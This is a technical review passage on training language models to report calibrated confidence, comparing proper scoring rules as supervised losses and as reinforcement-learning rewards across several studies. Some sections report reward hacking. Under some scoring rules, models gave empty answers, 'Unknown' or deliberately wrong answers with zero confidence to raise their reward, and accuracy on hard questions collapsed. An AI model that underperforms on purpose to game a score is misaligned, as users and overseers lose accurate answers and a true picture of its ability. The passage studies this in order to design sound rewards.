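If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being correct, the loss is lowest when the model always states 67%. Splitting its statements between 33% and 100% would give the same average but a higher loss, because the loss equals the Brier score of the average plus the variance of the stated values. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the best token is always the one nearest to the true probability. A loss built in the same way from another proper rule could favor a different token, because the point where the best token changes need not lie halfway between neighboring tokens.

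Li, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. They then tested the models on other HotpotQA questions and four new datasets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before / after | Average ECE, before / after | Average AUC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
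| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.52 / 0.68 |

The rise in AUC shows that the method did more than lower every confidence statement by a similar amount. Part of the improvement carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. When the Llama model rated its confidence as "high," "medium" or "low," the average AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors and used one answer per question, whereas a competing method, SaySelf, needed two hours and a hundred answers per question.

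The three models were trained with the same loss, yet Qwen's calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.42, about ten times Llama's. Strict propriety determines the best confidence to state, but not how close training gets to it. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration also depends on the data, the model's architecture and the optimization. One possible obstacle is that the gradient for each confidence token is proportional to the token's current probability, as with the Brier loss in the sigmoid example, so a model that almost always outputs "95%" will be slow to learn to output "40%".

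Another approach gives the model a target number for each answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular answer (1 if correct, 0 if not). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers a target of 30%. In tests with Qwen3-8B, weighting the two parts equally best separated right answers from wrong ones.

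These targets partly reflect information that the model may not have when it reports its confidence. If it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, ordinary training on the target tokens would train it to report 80% after 60% of its answers and 30% after the rest, even though the answers in both groups would be right 60% of the time. ConfTuner's loss would instead lead the same model to report 60% every time.

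Li, Wu and colleagues compared ConfTuner with prompting and with other kinds of training targets, so their results do not show that the Brier score is better than the other proper rules. No published study appears to have fine-tuned the same language model to state its confidence under supervised logarithmic, Brier and spherical losses and compared the calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares all three, but as rewards in reinforcement learning.

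## Scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. In forecasting, the model reasons about a question in words, states a probability, and receives a reward when the event resolves. Any scoring rule can serve as the reward, because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished answer, whereas supervised training needs the slope of the loss. Recent forecasting studies often use group-relative training. The best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps.

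1. The model writes several answers to one question, each with its own reasoning and probability.
2. The training program scores each probability against the outcome.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

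Some rewards combine a scoring rule with a term for answering correctly, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), but the scoring rule can be the whole reward when the agent is forecasting an event.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two answers, one reporting 60% and the other 80%. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
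|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Reward for 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 80% | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |

The two reports are equally far from the truth, so neither scores higher on average. In any single case, though, one of them scores higher, depending on the outcome.

The update is proportional to the score, so nothing in this procedure resembles risk aversion. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting the group's average score multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 1/K for K answers but does not otherwise change it. All strictly proper rules therefore have the same target, as in supervised training. In practice, however, training stops early, samples and outcomes are partly random, and some algorithms alter the scores before using them.

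The rule's weight function w affects what the model learns before training stops. If all the reports in a group lie close to r, an answer that reports r_i has an advantage of about

w(r)(y − r)(r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the group's mean report. For an event with true probability p, the average push on the reports is proportional to w(r)(p − r) times the variance of the reports. If every answer in the group states the same probability, the model learns nothing from that question.

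On a single question, a larger w increases the signal and the noise by the same factor. If the true probability is 90% and the reports are near 80%, y − r is about 0.2 with probability 90% and about −0.8 with probability 10%. Its average is about 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, and w multiplies both. But the same parameters are used for thousands of questions, and the questions whose reports lie where w is large have more influence on them.

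### One model trained under five rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Benjamin Turtel, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, under five strictly proper scoring rules. Each run used the same starting model, data and settings. The model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date and forecast yes/no events in the news, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026.

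The data consisted of 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, and 28.5% of the test events happened. Each run took 200 steps with a batch size of 32 and eight answers per question, so the model saw at most 6,400 different questions, less than one pass through the training data.

Besides the three standard rules, Turtel and colleagues used two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), from a family that Buja and colleagues introduced. The weight function of Beta(2,8) peaks at a report of 12.5%, and that of Beta(8,8) at 50%. The second column of the table shows how strongly each rule weights errors at 10% compared with errors at 50%. The results cover five answers to each test question. Lower Brier scores are better.

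| Reward | w at 10% ÷ w at 50% | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
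| None (untrained) | – | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five trained models had a significantly better Brier score than the untrained one. For comparison, a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

The Beta(8,8) model was by far the worst calibrated of the five, which the shape of its weight function may explain. Under this rule, reporting 60% for an event with a 50% chance lowers the expected score by 0.014, but reporting 20% for an event with a 10% chance lowers it by only 0.0003. Most of the events did not happen, so many of the best forecasts were low probabilities, where the rule hardly penalizes errors.

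When Turtel and colleagues scored every model under all five rules, only the Brier-trained and log-trained models had the best score under their own rule. The log-trained model also had the best Beta(2,8) score, and the Brier-trained model had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models. A model that had reached the optimum for its own rule should have had the best score under that rule, apart from chance and differences between the training and test questions. The choice of rule therefore seems to have affected how far training progressed in 200 steps more than which forecasts it moved the models toward.

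Small gaps in the table also depend on how many answers the researchers sampled per question. With one answer instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model had the lowest Brier score and the Brier-trained model came third, with a score only 0.0002 higher.

### Repeating the runs

Because chance affects each training run, Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the logarithmic reward and three with the Brier reward, using different random seeds. The table gives the mean and range for each reward.

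| Measure | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.165 (0.164 to 0.167) | 0.166 (0.164 to 0.168) |
| Log score | −0.513 (−0.518 to −0.510) | −0.524 (−0.527 to −0.520) |
| ECE | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| AUC | 0.740 (0.735 to 0.743) | 0.740 (0.733 to 0.752) |

The clearest difference is in log score, where every log-trained model beat every Brier-trained one. If the reward made no difference, this would happen one time in 20. The gap in calibration error is about twice its standard error, but the ranges overlap, and three runs per rule are too few to rule out chance. The log-trained models even had a slightly better Brier score on average, the reverse of the order in the single runs.

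### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues used a method that Ville Satopää and others published in 2021 to split each model's improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest, such as different answers to the same question. The split is an estimate because the method fits a model with normal distributions to the forecasts and outcomes.

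The table gives each part's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the model became worse in that respect.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The largest improvement for every model was a reduction in bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model's probabilities were too high on average.

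The models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rewards reached similar overall scores in different ways. The log-trained model became more consistent, while the Brier-trained model extracted more information. The six repeated runs showed the same contrast, so it is better supported than the small differences in overall scores. It also explains how the two groups could have the same mean AUC, since either more information or less noise improves a ranking.

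If that is right, the Brier-trained model should gain more from combining several answers, which removes noise. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers raised the Brier-trained model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752.

The length of the reasoning may explain part of the difference in information. The Beta(8,8) and Brier-trained models wrote the longest answers and had the largest gains in information. The Beta(8,8) model's answers were about seven times as long as the spherical model's. The comparison held the number of training steps constant but not the amount of reasoning, so it cannot separate a rule's direct effect on the probabilities from its effect through longer answers.

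The experiment also covers only one model and one set of questions, and three of the five rules had only a single run. All the runs used the same learning rate and other settings, which may have suited some rules better than others. Turtel and colleagues limited every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log score could never fall below −6.9. This removed the unlimited penalty that most distinguishes the logarithmic rule from the others.

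### Dividing by the standard deviation

Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips one step of standard GRPO. After subtracting the group's average, standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can turn a proper reward into an improper one.

Take a group of reports close to r, and let s be their standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of about w(r)|y − r|s. Dividing the advantage from the beginning of this section by this amount leaves

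(r_i − r̄)/s if the event happens, and −(r_i − r̄)/s if it does not.

Both w and the size of y − r cancel, so each update raises the reports if the event happens and lowers them by the same amount if it does not, regardless of the rule or the current report. The average update is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is also the slope of the expected score under the improper linear rule. The reports therefore keep rising toward 1 if p is above 1/2 and keep falling toward 0 if p is below 1/2.

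In the example with reports of 60% and 80%, division changes the advantage of the 80% report to +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. Its average advantage is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 instead of zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, no matter how far apart the reports are. All strictly proper rules for yes/no events then produce identical updates.

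In larger groups with widely spread reports, some of the original incentive survives. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the expected update in a very large group points toward a distorted target. For a yes/no event, the odds of this target are

p/(1 − p) × σ0/σ1,

where σ1 and σ0 are the standard deviations of the scores when the event happens and when it does not. (The formula leaves out a small constant that the algorithm adds to avoid dividing by zero.) If the reports are spread evenly around 50%, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is correct. If the reports cluster near r, the ratio σ0/σ1 is about r/(1 − r), so the log-odds of the target equal logit p + logit r.

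The target therefore moves as the model approaches it. For an event with a 70% chance, the update first pulls reports near 50% toward 70%. Once reports reach 70%, the target is 84%, and once they reach 84%, it is 93%.

### Tests of the effect

Bereket and Leskovec had found this overconfidence experimentally in 2025. They first simulated a simple model that assigned one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to each of 20 categories of events. Each category had its own true rate, and the reward was the logarithmic score. With the division, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every other category. Without the division, its reports matched the true rates.

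They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments.

| | ECE, simulated | AUC, simulated | ECE, gene data | AUC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

The calculation above predicts the first number in the table. When true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, so reporting 99% for all of them gives an error of 24 points. The AUC also falls, because a model that reports 99% for both a 60% event and a 90% event no longer ranks them. Accuracy, the share of events for which the model favored the correct outcome, barely changed in either experiment, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the problem.

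PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic reward, but they calculated that a Brier reward would produce a similar bias.

Ye and colleagues tested both rewards on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that searched a news archive before forecasting events from the prediction market Polymarket. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the researchers used Brier's original score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The untrained model scored 0.731.

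| Reward | Brier score, no division | Brier score, division | Log score, no division | Log score, division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.673 | 0.763 | −1.515 | −2.005 |
| Logarithmic | 0.687 | 0.779 | −1.542 | −2.127 |

With the division, both models performed worse than the untrained one. The model trained with the Brier reward and the division gave 121 invalid forecasts out of 3,188, which lowered its scores, but the damage remained significant when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can in theory make reports either more or less extreme, but in these runs it made them more extreme.

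The division worsened the Brier score by about 0.09 under either reward, roughly six times as much as the score changed (about 0.015) when switching between the two proper rules. The Brier reward did slightly better on both measures here, but the logarithmic reward did better in Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs. Ye and colleagues report only one run for each combination, so the conflict may be due to chance.

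Their logarithmic reward was also not quite proper, because they treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when scoring the outcome. For a yes/no event, a model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0 whenever it believes the probability is below about 0.27%.

Levy (2026) got a different result in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Models trained on resolved questions using GRPO with the division settled on 50% for every question instead of drifting toward 0 or 1. Levy suggests that single outcomes were too noisy for the models to learn from.

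To study this noise, Levy used school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A model rewarded based on the true number answered correctly about 75% of the time. A model rewarded based on a random yes/no outcome with that probability answered correctly about 65% of the time, slightly below the roughly 67.5% for a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

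The division may have caused some of this damage, since it would have pushed a model that correctly answered 70 toward 100. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens the results.

The division does less harm in the tasks that first made GRPO popular, such as mathematics problems with definite answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but hurts when they are noisy and close together. Forecast scores are often noisy and close together.

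### Showing a model its scores without training it

A model can also respond to a scoring rule that appears only in its prompt. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four language models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. After each question, a model saw the correct answer and a score for its stated confidence. Without changing the models' parameters, the researchers then put the record of the game into the prompt for each test question, along with an instruction to reason step by step.

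For questions with k possible answers and a stated confidence of c, the score was

log₂(kc) for a right answer and log₂(k(1 − c)/(k − 1)) for a wrong one.

This is the logarithmic rule with constants added so that a random guess with honest confidence earns zero. The game displayed the scores multiplied by 30. On a question with four choices, a confidence of 90% earned 55 points if the answer was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. A confidence of 99% earned 60 or lost 187.

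The average calibration error across all models and three sets of test questions was 0.311 with neither the record of the game nor the instruction to reason step by step, 0.279 with the record alone, 0.166 with the instruction alone and 0.130 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from step-by-step reasoning, but the record also helped.

Fang and colleagues then replaced the logarithmic scores with what they call a symmetric linear rule, which pays c − 1/k for a right answer and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it is not. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score is

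q(c − 1/k) − (1 − q)(c − 1/k) = (2q − 1)(c − 1/k).

The expected reward is linear in c and has no peak at c = q, so apart from constants this is the improper linear rule again. With four choices and a 60% chance of being right, an agent that honestly reports 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.07, while one that reports 99% gets 0.148.

The experiment therefore compared a proper rule with an improper one, and the models behaved almost the same under both. Across two models and two sets of questions, calibration error was about 0.01 lower with the logarithmic scores, a difference that Fang and colleagues consider small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Models that maximized the linear score would have used only the ends of the scale.

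The models probably responded to parts of the prompt other than the scoring rule. Under both rules, the record showed their accuracy and average confidence so far and whether they were overconfident, and the prompt included an instruction to adjust. A model could follow this instruction without considering how the score worked. Healy and Kagel's participants likewise reported a 60% chance truthfully even though the linear rule rewarded exaggeration. A better test would show models only the formulas or the scores, without telling them whether they were overconfident, and would compare the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules on the same questions.

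### A new report or a new belief

When two rewards produce models with different forecasts, the models may hold different beliefs or state the same beliefs differently. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model than for a person, because a model may not have a single belief behind its answers. A workable definition of its belief is the probability that best fits the information it has found and used.

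Group-relative training can change both a model's belief and the confidence it states. It reinforces every word of a successful answer, including the reasoning, and a model that searches for news also learns which searches led to good scores. The large differences in length between the answers of Turtel and colleagues' models are evidence that the reward changed how the models reasoned. The game in REHEARSE changed stated confidence without any training, but it may also have changed the belief, since a record of past mistakes is evidence about how likely the next answer is to be right.

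AUC, which measures discrimination, gives a partial test of whether training did more than relabel the reports. Relabeling them while preserving their order, for example by turning every 40% into 30% and every 20% into 12%, would not change AUC. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, calibration error fell by about half or more under four of the five rules, while AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03. Relabeling could therefore account for much of the improvement, but not all of it. A higher AUC does not prove that a model learned more about the events, because less random variation in its answers can also raise AUC.

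Ye and colleagues tested the role of evidence more directly. They saved the articles the agent found before training with the Brier reward and those it found after. They then gave both collections to several models that could not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
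|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model forecast better with the articles the trained agent had found, so training had improved the search. The larger gain came from how the model used the articles. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. More than half of this advantage remained when neither model had any articles, which suggests that training changed how the model assigns probabilities in general.

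Ye and colleagues call the larger gain an improvement in reporting, but it covers everything that happens after the search. Some of it may come from the model drawing better conclusions from the articles, which would improve its beliefs even if it reported them no more faithfully.

Researchers could then use separate questions to fit an increasing curve for each model that converts its reports into observed frequencies, and compare the models' corrected forecasts. If the log-trained and Brier-trained models no longer differed, the two rewards probably changed only the reports. Any remaining difference would suggest different beliefs or different amounts of noise, and averaging many answers from each model would help distinguish these explanations.

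Researchers could also infer the belief from other behavior. A model that states 80% but accepts bets as if the probability were 90% has probably learned to shade its reports. ConfTuner, the supervised method from the previous section, improved a model's "high," "medium" and "low" ratings as well as the percentages it had trained on, which suggests that the training changed more than which numbers the model states. None of this evidence comes from comparing beliefs under different rewards. Researchers could make that comparison by repeating Ye and colleagues' exchange of articles with one agent trained on the logarithmic reward and another on the Brier reward.

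## Paying for a correct answer and honest confidence together

The models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* forecast events that the researchers had chosen. But when a language model answers a question and then states its confidence, it is forecasting whether an answer it chose is correct. If a proper score is the whole reward, the model can earn the maximum by answering "Unknown," which counts as wrong, and stating 0% confidence.

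Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and kept training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. Developers who want both correct answers and honest confidence therefore add a bonus for correct answers. The required size of the bonus depends on the scoring rule.

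### How large the bonus must be

Let p be the probability that the model's chosen answer is correct, r its stated confidence, and c the bonus for a correct answer. The bonus does not depend on r, so the best confidence to state is still p. A model that states it expects a total reward of

V(p) = c·p + G(p),

where G is the expected score for an honest report. The model has an incentive to give its best answer only if V rises with p. The slope of V is c + G′(p), and because G is convex, this slope is smallest at p = 0. There G′(0) = S1(0) − S0(0), so the condition is

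c ≥ S0(0) − S1(0).

When the stated confidence is zero, a correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove this for a fixed bonus. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence.

The table shows V(p) for a bonus of 1. The Brier reward is −(y − r)², and the spherical values are lowered by 1 so that every row starts at 0.

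| Chance of being right | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1 |

With the Brier score, V(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The spherical rule also meets the condition, since the slope of V is zero at p = 0 and positive everywhere else. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19, less than the 0 for a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence. The model does better with a good answer than with a surely wrong one only if the good answer has at least a 65% chance of being right. Below 27%, even a slight drop in accuracy raises the expected reward.

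No finite bonus fixes this for the pure logarithmic rule, because its penalty for a correct answer with zero confidence is infinite. Limiting reports to between 0.1% and 99.9% makes the penalty finite, but at a report of 0.1%, a wrong answer still scores ln 0.999 − ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 more than a correct one before the bonus, so the bonus must be at least that large. With a bonus of 1, reports would have to be limited to between 27% and 73%.

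The required bonus depends on the scale of the score as well as its shape. The quadratic reward in the first section has twice the weight of the Brier reward used here and needs a bonus of 2. On the common scale, the quadratic rule needs a bonus of 4 and the spherical rule needs 3.4.

A simple model of a user gives an intuitive reason why the Brier score works with a bonus of 1. Suppose the user draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and uses the model's answer only if its stated confidence r is at least t. A used answer earns 1 − t if it is correct and loses t if it is wrong, while an unused answer earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, the payoff is r·y − r²/2, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this is half of y − (r − y)², the Brier reward with its bonus.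 A more accurate answer with honest confidence therefore never leaves such a user worse off on average.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call training with this reward RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states its confidence. They used group-relative training without dividing by the standard deviation, and compared RLCR with training on correctness alone.

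Both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. One pair of models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, the researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. Another pair trained on 15,000 math problems. Each cell gives the result for training on correctness alone, then for RLCR.

| Training data and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
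| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Math, similar tasks | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Math, five other tasks | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA test questions could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was much better calibrated than the alternative, but its average calibration error was still large, at more than 20 points.

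The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline was a second 7B model trained to judge the first one's answers. With log loss, this judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tasks, close to RLCR's results. On math, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.78. But this approach requires training and running two large models.

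The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also improved calibration on HotpotQA for two other models, with an error of 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

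Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic score with a bonus of 1. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. The log-trained model did this almost every time and got nothing right, while the Brier-trained model was right 34.4% of the time.

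On HotpotQA, the log-trained model did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-trained model, and its calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.03. However, the test questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them, while many training questions did not. The model could have collapsed on questions with missing evidence without lowering its score on this test.

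### Fixing the answer first

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward with no bonus, and its models keep answering. The model first writes its answer, which the training program then treats as part of the question. Only the confidence that follows earns a reward, and only the tokens that state it receive updates. The model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer, so the task is an ordinary forecast of a fixed event.

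The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward treats 0 as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9%. A model that maximizes this reward should say 10 only if it is at least 97.8% sure.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which it had not been trained on, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, calibration error stayed at about 0.29, although AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

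Accuracy could still drift, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence. In tests with four other models, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in either direction. The main limitation is that this training does nothing to improve the answers.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier score, starting from their correctness-trained model and updating only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that training on correctness may have left the model with too little variety in its outputs, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

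### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

When their reward included a bonus for correct answers, Damani and colleagues saw deliberate wrong answers only in the toy task, but Tan and colleagues saw them on ordinary questions too. Tan's group trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a bonus of 1 and several scores, including a Brier score with double weight. With the double weight, V(p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for any answer whose chance of being right is above 0 but below 50%.

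The table shows accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions from the modified HotpotQA and on the hardest questions from two math datasets. The second column gives a threshold for the chance of being right. Below it, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher on average.

| Reward | Break-even chance | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
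| Correctness only | None | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Brier | None | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Brier, double weight | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, 0.19 weight | None | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 42.6% |

On HotpotQA, the double-weight Brier score cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. By the end of training, it answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. The last row shows that the logarithmic rule is safe when its weight is low enough. Multiplying the score by 0.19 has the same effect as raising the bonus to 5.3, which is enough here because the lowest confidence the model could state was about 0.5%.

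An incentive to answer wrongly does not always lower accuracy. On the hard BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time, well below both break-even points, yet its accuracy hardly fell. With Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, the order of the two rules was reversed. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 42.0% with the logarithmic score, 29.8% with the double-weight Brier score and 39.8% with a reward for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues do not establish when the problem occurs. The model's behavior before training may matter. If it starts by saying "not enough information" with high confidence, a logarithmic score penalizes that answer heavily, so training may eliminate it before the model learns to lower its confidence.

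Some developers may want a model to say "Unknown" when its answer would probably be wrong. But a model that stops attempting hard questions during training can't learn to solve them. Damani and colleagues also see this risk in rewards for abstaining.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee full accuracy either. With the Brier score and its bonus, a correct answer given with confidence r earns 2r more than a wrong one, which is only 0.2 at 10% confidence. At zero confidence the gap is zero, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this may make learning sensitive to the training data. One of the paper's remedies is to cut the weight of the Brier score to a third, which leaves a gap of at least two thirds at every confidence. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards meets the condition but gives even less credit than the Brier reward for improving on hard questions, and its accuracy on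 hard DeepMath questions was only 29.2%.

The condition is also a quick check on other rewards. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a weighted Brier loss, so a wrong answer never scores more than −1. That isn't enough by itself, because if the weight were above 2, a correct answer with zero confidence would score less than a wrong one with zero confidence. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls this problem the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut. Its reward adds β for confident correct answers and unconfident wrong ones, and subtracts β in the other two cases. Before this adjustment, a correct answer scores 1, apart from a bonus for previously unsolved questions, so the shortcut disappears only if β is at most 0.5.

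### Different weights, different confidence

Tan and colleagues also compared strictly proper rewards that all meet the condition but have different weight functions. They gave each reward the same range of best expected values, from 0 for an answer certain to be wrong to 1 for one certain to be right. In theory, a reward with little weight near certainty will penalize overconfidence only slightly.

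The most extreme of these rewards has less than a tenth of the Brier reward's weight at 90%. Gemma trained with it was right 43% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 82%. With the Brier reward, it was right 42% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 36%. Switching between two proper rewards thus changed average confidence by 46 points while accuracy stayed almost the same.

Smaller differences had less consistent effects. Three rewards with more weight near certainty should have made Gemma more cautious than the Brier reward did, but its average confidence was 2 to 9 points above its accuracy. Across the other models and datasets, overconfidence generally fell as the weight moved toward certainty.

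### Confidence that does not change

Some models barely respond to a calibration reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest, which ran for 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so the result shows only that calibration was hard to achieve in their setup.

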